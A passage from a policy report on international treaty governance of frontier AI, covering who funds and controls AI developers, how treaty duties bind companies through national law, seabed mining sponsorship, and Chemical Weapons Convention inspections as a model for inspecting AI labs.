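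The cloud companies spend even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the same quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the year, far above the $527 billion estimate that Chatham House used.

Anthropic's expenses for one quarter were twice the NSF's budget for all of 2026. Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion that year to cover every science it supports, and the Trump administration requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

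Some public AI programmes are growing. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme involving more than 15 federal agencies to use AI in science. The administration also wants $1.2 billion for supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, a programme with no funding in earlier years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

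The comparison is not exact. AI companies spend much of their money on serving customers, and OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025. More than a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud division. On the public side, totals for AI research can include projects that are only partly about AI, and they would leave out secret programmes. Executive Gov (2024) reported on a federal request for $3.1 billion, of which $1.9 billion was for work mainly about AI. But these problems are too small to explain the gap. A tenth of what the four companies invested in that quarter would be about $21 billion, more than the NSF's budget, the Genesis commitments and the two requests combined.

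### Chinese and Gulf developers

China's leading developers are companies too. In Stanford's count for 2025, Alibaba produced 11 notable models, DeepSeek four and Moonshot three. Alibaba is an internet group with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund. Moonshot is a start-up founded the same year, and Alibaba is one of its investors.

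The Chinese state owns stakes in some of the country's AI companies. Investment funds belonging to several cities bought shares in Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University. In 2021 a state-controlled firm bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The purpose was presumably influence, since such a small stake brings in little money. The state also has legal powers over these companies that do not depend on owning shares in them.

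The datasets are of limited help in distinguishing private companies from state-owned ones. The "industry" category in Epoch's database can include state-owned companies. Epoch's chip estimates also group all mainland Chinese buyers together, so they do not separate state-owned telephone companies from private firms like Alibaba. By these estimates, the group held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

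In the Gulf, states own developers outright. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released the large language model Falcon 180B in 2023. It rented the chips to train the model from a private company, Amazon. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. But none of the 20 organisations in Stanford's chart of notable models for 2025 is from the Gulf.

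Gulf states have more influence on frontier AI as investors than as developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought into Anthropic in 2025. Foreign governments therefore partly fund two private American developers, though their minority stakes do not let them run the companies.

### How private frontier AI is

Ownership and control can also be separate within a company. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of it and Google 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no votes. Lichtenberg writes that the seven founders keep control through a special share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes control as more divided. The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, but a trust whose members have no financial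 interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. A government that wanted a promise from Anthropic would have to deal with the board and the founders, because the company's largest investors could not make that promise for them.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (Desouza, 2026) reports that US federal spending on AI contracts is rising sharply and is concentrated in the Defense Department. But these contracts give Washington less leverage over AI companies than it has over weapons contractors. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, that is just over 1 per cent of its revenue in a single recent quarter, so it can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

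Supplying land and electricity may give governments more influence over AI developers than being a customer does, because a developer can replace a customer more easily than it can replace several hundred megawatts of power. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, both of which still do weapons work. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, generates electricity for the Memphis grid that supplies Colossus.

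The US government has also started to buy shares in companies in the AI supply chain, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed investors to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an American sovereign wealth fund.

The premise that companies develop frontier AI therefore holds for the leading American developers in ownership, operation, funding and decision-making. It holds for China in operation, but less clearly in ownership and decision-making. It is mostly wrong for the Gulf's own developers, which are not at the frontier.

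Companies took the lead in building frontier AI fairly recently, partly because governments chose not to spend the money. Governments could still change that, but the Pentagon's first request for its own AI infrastructure was too small to pay for the hardware in Colossus, xAI's supercomputer.

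## How a state's treaty obligation becomes a legal duty on a company

Treaties on chemicals, aviation, shipping and seabed mining all apply to private firms through national law. Companies are generally not parties to treaties and almost never have duties directly under them. Some treaties do give companies rights directly, such as investment treaties that let foreign investors bring claims against governments.

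The link between a state's treaty promise and a company's legal duties is central to *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The judges wrote that a treaty's rules take effect for companies because the states that accepted the treaty must use their power over those companies.

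### From the treaty to the company and back

In a hypothetical treaty, each state promises that no company under its jurisdiction will train an AI model above a certain size without independent safety tests. The table traces that promise through seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States accept the treaty | An agreed text | An obligation on each state party | An important state stays out, or the text is too vague to apply |
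| 2. Legislatures pass implementing legislation | The state's obligation | Duties and offences in national law | The legislature does nothing, or exempts some companies |
| 3. A regulator licenses or registers companies | Applications | A list of companies and the conditions they must meet | Companies work without a licence, or the regulator approves everyone |
| 4. Companies make declarations | Company records | A list of large training runs and data centres | Companies lie, or split a run to stay below the threshold |
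| 5. Inspectors check | Declarations and access to sites | Confirmation, or evidence of a breach | Inspectors lack access or expertise, or never learn of a secret site |
| 6. The state punishes breaches | Evidence | Fines, prison sentences or loss of a licence | Breaking the rule costs less than obeying it |
| 7. The state answers to other states | A complaint | An explanation, a correction or compensation | A powerful state ignores the complaint |

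Steps two to six take place mostly inside one country, so whether a treaty affects what a company does depends largely on ordinary domestic regulation. The steps also depend on one another. For example, skilled inspectors are of little use if the statute exempts the largest company.

In some countries a treaty becomes part of national law as soon as the state ratifies it. Even there, a treaty that regulates industry usually also needs legislation, because courts generally cannot fine or imprison anyone until a statute defines the offence and the penalty.

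A licence gives the government more power than a register, because the company cannot start without approval and can lose that approval later. Declarations are more useful when officials can compare them with other records, such as a cloud supplier's. International inspectors usually cannot search private premises on their own authority, so national law has to require the company to admit them, as US rules do for some civil nuclear plants.

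A state's own laws or constitution do not excuse a breach of its international obligations. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ordered the United States to do everything it could to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national, while his case was pending. The decision lay with the governor of Arizona, but the court held that the federal government had to pass the order on and that the governor had to respect the country's international commitments. Arizona executed LaGrand anyway. The court later ruled that the United States had breached the order, but an international court can do little to enforce a state's obligations.

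### When a company's act counts as an act of the state

If a company breaks a treaty rule, other states may want to treat the breach as its government's own. The legal test for this is called attribution. The most widely used version is in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly. Courts generally treat the articles, which are not a treaty, as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

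By default, the conduct of a private person or company is not an act of the state, even when that person or company is one of its nationals. Four of the articles matter most for companies.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, police forces and provincial governments. Everything they do in an official capacity, including commercial activity, counts as an act of the state. A state cannot avoid responsibility by denying in its own law that a body is one of its organs.

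Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to use governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. If a statute let an AI company certify its competitors' models, its certification decisions would probably count as acts of the state, but its own training runs would not.

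Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions or control must relate to the particular act. In the 1980s the United States funded and supplied the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A UN criminal tribunal later applied a looser test, "overall control", to armed groups in the former Yugoslavia, but it was deciding whether a conflict was international, not whether a state was responsible.

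State ownership of a company does not by itself satisfy Article 8. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to attribute one seizure of property by a state-owned oil company to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result.

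Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct that it adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not treat the initial attack as an act of Iran, though it found that Iran had failed to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

Under these tests, little of what frontier developers do counts as an act of a state. A contractor that builds warheads to the government's order is acting on its instructions, but the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI do not make the companies' training runs acts of the United States. Saudi Arabia owns the developer Humain, but the company is in principle legally separate from the state. China's 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's subsidiary would matter only if officials used it to direct a particular act.

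A treaty that only prohibited states from doing something would leave most AI companies free to do it. States can agree on a stricter rule, as they did for private activities in outer space, but most treaties on industry require each state to regulate its companies.

### Due diligence, conduct and result

A state can be responsible for its own failure to act even when it is not responsible for what a private party did. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who led an international commission marking the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice. This duty to take reasonable measures is called due diligence.

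Lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union each took on an obligation of result when they promised to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and good intentions would not have excused a failure to destroy them all. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) described it as a duty "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". A state can meet this duty even if a company breaks the rules, and can breach it by supervising companies badly.

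In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the ICJ held that due diligence requires a state to adopt rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor public and private operators. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard can rise with new scientific knowledge and must be stricter for riskier activities. Supervision that was adequate for the AI models of 2023 might therefore be inadequate for much more capable ones.

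Obligations of conduct are easier for governments to accept, because no government can guarantee that every company will obey. But a breach is harder to prove, since the accused state can argue that its efforts were reasonable. If a single violation could do irreversible harm, a promise of best efforts may not be enough. An AI treaty could combine obligations of conduct with obligations of result. It could require results where governments have direct control, such as passing a licensing law by a certain date and admitting inspectors, and require due diligence over what companies then do.

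### Which state must act

A state can regulate anyone within its territory and its nationals abroad, including companies incorporated under its law. It normally needs another state's consent, though, to send police or inspectors into that state. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, both the United States and the United Arab Emirates could regulate the work. Each could also leave regulation to the other, so a treaty needs to specify which of them must act.

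The deep seabed lies outside every state's territory, so the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea relies on a company's nationality and who controls it. The convention set up the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to manage mining there. A private company needs a contract with the ISA and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it also needs that state's sponsorship. States are free to refuse, and the convention requires a deliberate decision to sponsor because its drafters did not think nationality alone would make a company comply.

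### The 2011 opinion on seabed mining

In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources to explore for polymetallic nodules, seabed rocks that contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. Tonga sponsored a similar application. Nauru then worried about the cost of an accident. It argued that a country with a mine on land risks only what it already has, but that liability for damage at sea could cost it "more than it actually has". The ISA's governing council put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the tribunal that handles seabed mining. The chamber's eleven judges answered unanimously in February 2011.

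ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber said that a sponsoring state must use due diligence to make the company comply with its contract and the convention. The state also has direct obligations, such as assisting the ISA, taking precautions where the science is uncertain and ensuring that pollution victims can claim compensation. The tribunal's summary, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), adds that the state's environmental rules must be at least as strict as the ISA's and that the company's duties must be enforceable.

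The judges gave poor countries no general exemption because they feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries there to get lighter regulation. This would create sponsoring states "of convenience", a problem already familiar from ship registration.

Nauru got much of the reassurance it wanted on liability. A state has to pay for damage by a company it sponsors only if the state failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage. Suppose an accident does $500 million of damage and the company can pay only $100 million. Nobody has to pay the other $400 million if the state had proper laws and enforced them, or if it was careless but that did not cause the accident.

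Some governments had argued that the sponsoring state should cover whatever the company could not pay. The judges found no basis for this in the convention and suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund. The convention explicitly protects diligent states, so the judges had little room to make them cover the shortfall. An AI treaty could provide for such shortfalls in advance by requiring insurance or a compensation fund. The judges noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution impose liability without fault but limit the amount.

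### The Metals Company

Both the Nauruan and the Tongan applicant later became subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian business. The company held exploration contracts from the ISA for years, then turned to the United States, which has never ratified the convention. Congress passed a law in 1980 to license American seabed miners until an international treaty replaced it, and the law is still in force. In April 2025 the company's US subsidiary used that law to apply to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

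In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together, and the subsidiary filed a new, larger application for about 65,000 square kilometres, the size of Lithuania, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*. NOAA accepted it as complete in April. *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that NOAA also certified a separate application to explore about 122,000 square kilometres.

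On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over that certification, arguing that the agency had illegally kept the application materials from the public. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the two groups, describes the case in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on the combined exploration and mining application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

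Other companies have followed. A Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* found that companies had applied for or obtained US rights to an area in this part of the Pacific about half as large as the one the ISA has designated for mining there. Some of the claims overlap with areas the ISA has already contracted to others or reserved. Impossible Metals, a Californian company, has applied through both the US and ISA systems, according to Mexico Business News' *TMC Clears US Permit Hurdle Amid Deep-Sea Mining Debate*. Nobody has yet begun commercial mining in the deep sea.

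The legal dispute is about whether the mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bind a state that never accepted it. The United States has long treated seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. But the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *US Moves to Reduce Deep Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* (2026) that many regard a large part of the convention as customary law, which could bind the United States too. In July 2025, the council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) asked for a report on an inquiry into whether ISA contractors were meeting their obligations, according to a decision quoted by Greenpeace (2026). Experts told S&P Global that companies with US licences could face expensive litigation.

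The United States has a statute, a licensing system and a regulator for seabed mining, but it has not accepted an obligation to follow the ISA's rules, so it has no treaty duty to impose on companies through domestic law. The same gap would do more damage to an AI treaty, because most of the leading frontier developers are already American. The Metals Company had to look for a state outside the convention, but these developers would not need to move if the United States stayed out of an AI treaty.

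Even so, the company has not completely escaped the convention. Its parent is Canadian, and its offshore engineering partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland. Both countries are parties to the convention, which requires its parties not to recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules. These states could put pressure on the parent, the partner or the buyers of the metal if they were willing to quarrel with the US government.

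### Questions for any treaty on private industry

The mechanism suggests six practical questions for a treaty on frontier AI or any other private industry:

- Is there a statute? ITLOS held that a contract between a state and a company could not replace one, partly because outsiders might never see the contract and could not use it against the state.
- Does the company need a licence, so that a regulator can refuse permission before the work starts?
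- Must the company declare what it is doing, and can officials compare its declaration with records from someone else?
- Can inspectors enter the site, and do they know enough to recognise a breach?
- Is the penalty large enough to matter? A fine of a few million dollars would mean little to a company with Anthropic's revenue, but losing permission to train models would be serious.
- Can the company move elsewhere? This depends on which states stay outside the treaty and on what the company has to take with it. A seabed miner needs ships, a processing plant and buyers. A frontier developer needs staff, customers, electricity and a very large number of chips, and a state that controls any of these may be able to impose conditions wherever the company is registered.

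## Inspecting private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

International inspectors visit about 200 industrial chemical sites a year under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many of which belong to private companies. This makes the Convention the strongest example of how a treaty between states can reach private industry.

In 1993, soon after the Convention opened for signature, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied its likely effects on American business. The office's report, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the treaty's inspections of commercial plants as "unprecedented". Earlier arms control treaties had affected only a few private sites, such as the missile plant in Utah that Soviet inspectors monitored.

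The negotiators included commercial plants in the inspections because nearly all the chemicals that go into chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step. The equipment is also widely available, so a government could make weapons in an ordinary factory and satellite images would show nothing unusual.

### Which plants the Convention covers

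The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin that is on none of the Convention's lists. The head of the OPCW replied that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

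Because the ban is so broad, the Convention also lists specific chemicals in three schedules so that inspectors know where to look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no commercial use, namely warfare agents such as sarin and the ingredients for the last stage of making them. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and developing defences. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War.

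A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of organic (carbon-based) chemicals not on any of the lists. Inspectors are interested in these plants because of what their equipment could make. Oil refineries and explosives factories are exempt.

The thresholds in the table are annual amounts and come mainly from the Office of Technology Assessment. The numbers of sites and inspections come from the OPCW's (2025) report on 2024.

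| Category | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams at most laboratories | 100 grams at most laboratories | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other facilities | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

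Two articles of the Convention connect these categories to companies. Article VI allows states to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but they must declare the relevant sites and open them to inspection. Article VII requires each state to apply the Convention's prohibitions through its criminal law to everyone on its territory and to its nationals abroad. Each state must also set up a national authority to handle companies' declarations.

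Foreign ownership does not exempt a plant. In 1993 foreign-owned companies accounted for about a third of American chemical production, and the United States became responsible for their compliance too. Moving abroad also does little to help a company avoid the rules, because 193 states are parties to the convention and may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to the few that are not.

### A year at one plant

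Suppose a British company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers. A company must file a declaration if it makes more than one tonne of this chemical a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than ten. This company must therefore file a declaration and may be inspected, although it needs no licence from the national authority to make the chemical.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the work of the British national authority, which is part of a government ministry. In the autumn, companies enter their production forecasts for the coming year in the authority's online database. The authority must send the forecasts to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and it sent those for 2026 on 23 September 2025. After the year ends, companies report what they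 actually made, processed and used. The authority has 90 days from the end of the year to send these figures to the OPCW.

If the OPCW selects the plant for a routine inspection, it gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. The company briefs the inspectors on safety and how the plant works, and officials from the national authority accompany them. The team can stay up to 96 hours. It compares the declaration with production and sales records, examines the equipment and looks for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. It may also take samples.

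The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with their hosts within a day of finishing. They have ten days to write a report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the government can attach comments. If 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol were missing from the records, the OPCW would ask the British government for an explanation. The OPCW could not fine the company, but Britain could prosecute it.

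Most companies have little to do under the Convention. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, 253 of them reported amounts of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals too small for a full declaration, 66 reported large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals, and only nine made full declarations for Schedule 2. The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year, three at industrial sites and two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. Supervision is stricter for Schedule 1 chemicals, which organisations and individuals generally need a licence to make, possess or use. The authority issued licences to 11 organisations in 2025.

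### Why manufacturers helped to write the rules

The American chemical industry once opposed chemical weapons treaties. Some companies made poison gas in the First World War and successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, attitudes changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their reputation.

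In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, but they no longer made such weapons and so had no sales to lose. They also thought opposing a ban would look very bad, and they preferred to help write the treaty rather than have one imposed on them.

Executives from ten large companies met US officials regularly during the negotiations. In 1989 diplomats met representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity at a conference in Canberra, and an industry forum then began advising the negotiators in Geneva. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American group, said it had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" on technical questions.

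Governments were more reluctant than the chemical industry to open a wide range of plants to inspection. The early plans concentrated on plants making dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. In June 1991 the American industry association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, provided that the procedures protected legitimate business. This would have spread the burden more evenly. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to shield their young industries. The final treaty covered fewer plants than the companies had proposed.

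Small companies took much less interest. When US officials invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty in early 1993, only 110 took part.

### Trade secrets and managed access

Manufacturers' biggest worry about inspections was industrial espionage. An inspector from a competitor's country might learn how a company made a product more cheaply. The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies could manage this risk with preparation, for example by covering sensitive equipment. It added that inspections might increase the danger only slightly, since spies already had many other methods.

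Managed access is the Convention's main protection for inspected sites. A site may cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers from view, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If these measures leave a question unanswered, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to answer it another way. These rules were written mainly for challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another, but they also apply inside declared plants in the "other facilities" category.

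Chemical analysis makes this compromise easier. Inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the Convention, so the company does not have to reveal what else is in it.

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex governs the information that inspectors take away. The OPCW may request only the information it needs, must limit who can see it, and makes its staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A commission settles disputes over leaks, but under the annex the OPCW itself is not liable if a staff member breaks the rules.

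### Search warrants and *Bond v. United States*

In the United States, inspections also raised a constitutional problem because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that companies might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out.

In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 governs inspections of private plants. Inspectors normally enter with the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The government has to show that the Convention covers the plant and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons selected it properly, but it needs no evidence of wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable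 cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and a foreign government's suspicions might not meet that standard.

The Act met several of the industry's other demands. It exempted confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act and allowed companies to seek damages from the US government for harm done by inspectors. But it also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The Convention gives states no right to refuse inspections on national security grounds, and if every state claimed one, inspections would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

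Congress also passed the law late, about 18 months after the Convention came into force in 1997. Inspections of American commercial plants did not start until 2000.

The Act came before the Supreme Court in a case unrelated to the chemical industry. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a friend's child. She put two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon.

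In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction. Six of them held that Congress had not clearly meant the Act to cover an ordinary local assault. They did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack, though the other three would have ruled against the government on constitutional grounds. *Bond* left the rules for chemical plants intact. It should also pose little obstacle to an AI treaty, since frontier developers sell across state lines and Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty.

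### How much the inspectors check

The OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and recovered to 200 in both 2024 and 2025. OPCW (2025) approved a budget for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) pointed out that the 2027 figure merely restores the earlier level. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the agency from completing its plan for the year.

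At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites in 80 countries were open to inspection, and inspectors visited about 4 per cent of them that year. They concentrated on the most dangerous chemicals, visiting 39 per cent of Schedule 1 sites and 18 per cent of Schedule 2 sites. They visited 3 per cent of the other chemical production facilities, or each one every 32 years on average.

In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. These results are reassuring about the inspected plants, but inspectors took samples at only six of them, and results from 200 sites are weak evidence about the other 4,900.

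States file their annual declarations less reliably. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had filed declarations for 2025, including six with nothing to declare, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The United States, China, India and Russia were on time. A year earlier, 76 states met the deadline, but another 21 with activities to declare missed it.

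Exporting and importing states both report the same shipments, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, the figures disagreed on 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. Most of the mismatches are probably innocent, since countries can count mixtures differently or record a shipment in different years. But having so many of them would make a real diversion harder to notice.

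All this costs very little by the standards of the AI industry. The OPCW's entire budget for 2026 is about €83 million, less than Anthropic's average daily operating expenses in the third quarter of that year.

### What the inspections miss

Routine inspections depend on declarations, so a government can hide a weapons programme by not declaring it. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons anyway. Under questioning, Syria amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production plant and four research sites.

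The OPCW learned much more about Syria's chemical weapons programme after Assad fell in December 2024, and now thinks that more than 100 locations may have been involved. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The new government has cooperated enough for the organisation to restore Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Although the case is strong evidence that governments can cheat, it is weak evidence that private plants are hard to inspect, because Syria's programme was military.

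Challenge inspections were meant to deal with hidden sites. Any state party can request one anywhere on another's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no state is known to have requested one since the Convention came into force. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. A government may also fear a retaliatory request, or that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state.

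Routine inspections can also miss small private groups, because inspectors look for industrial quantities of chemicals at declared sites. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, two years before the Convention came into force. Even now, national police are responsible for finding such groups.

### What carries over to AI

The OPCW has no authority over AI companies. Its scientific advisers have studied how AI affects chemistry, but a developer does not have to declare a model or admit inspectors, even if the model could help someone design a nerve agent. Inspecting AI developers would require a new treaty.

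Andersson Sundén and his co-authors propose a new agency for this purpose, modelled on the OPCW, especially on how the OPCW involves industry. They examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring.

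These figures show what negotiators chose, which may not have worked, and the analysis comes from a two-day research event. Still, the practical case for an institution is convincing, because dozens of states could not each send inspectors to the same data centre.

Under the proposal, if the agency's continuous monitoring detected unusual computing activity, a challenge inspection would follow automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would remove one obstacle that has kept states from using challenge inspections against chemical weapons. But states would still have to agree on what counts as unusual, and a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

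An AI treaty could copy much of the Convention's legal framework, including declarations, national authorities, warrants and routine visits that imply no accusation. It could also cover companies far more thoroughly. If Belfield is right that rules need to focus on only five to ten companies, inspectors could visit every one of them several times a year. However, the treaty would have to drop the Convention's limits on visits per country. A state need not accept more than 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and other facilities combined. This cap spreads the burden fairly when 80 countries have sites, but most frontier AI development is in the United States and China.

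The biggest technical difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of a scheduled chemical. The closest parallel is the "other facilities", which come under the Convention because of what their equipment could produce. An AI treaty could similarly cover data centres above a certain number of chips. But inspectors there would have to judge whether a model was dangerous, without a laboratory test that gives a simple yes or no, like the test for sarin at a chemical plant.

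Trade secrets are also harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones. A chemical company can cover a machine and still let inspectors test a sample, but thoroughly testing an AI model may require access to the model itself, which is the developer's most valuable secret. Inspectors could run tests on the company's own computers without taking a copy, but they would need some assurance that they were testing the right model. Counting chips or checking security against theft would reveal much less.

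Recruitment would be another problem. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors say that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, but they give no source for either figure. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which forces out experienced people. An AI agency would need some people who could earn far more in industry, but it could leave chip counts and record checks to ordinary auditors.

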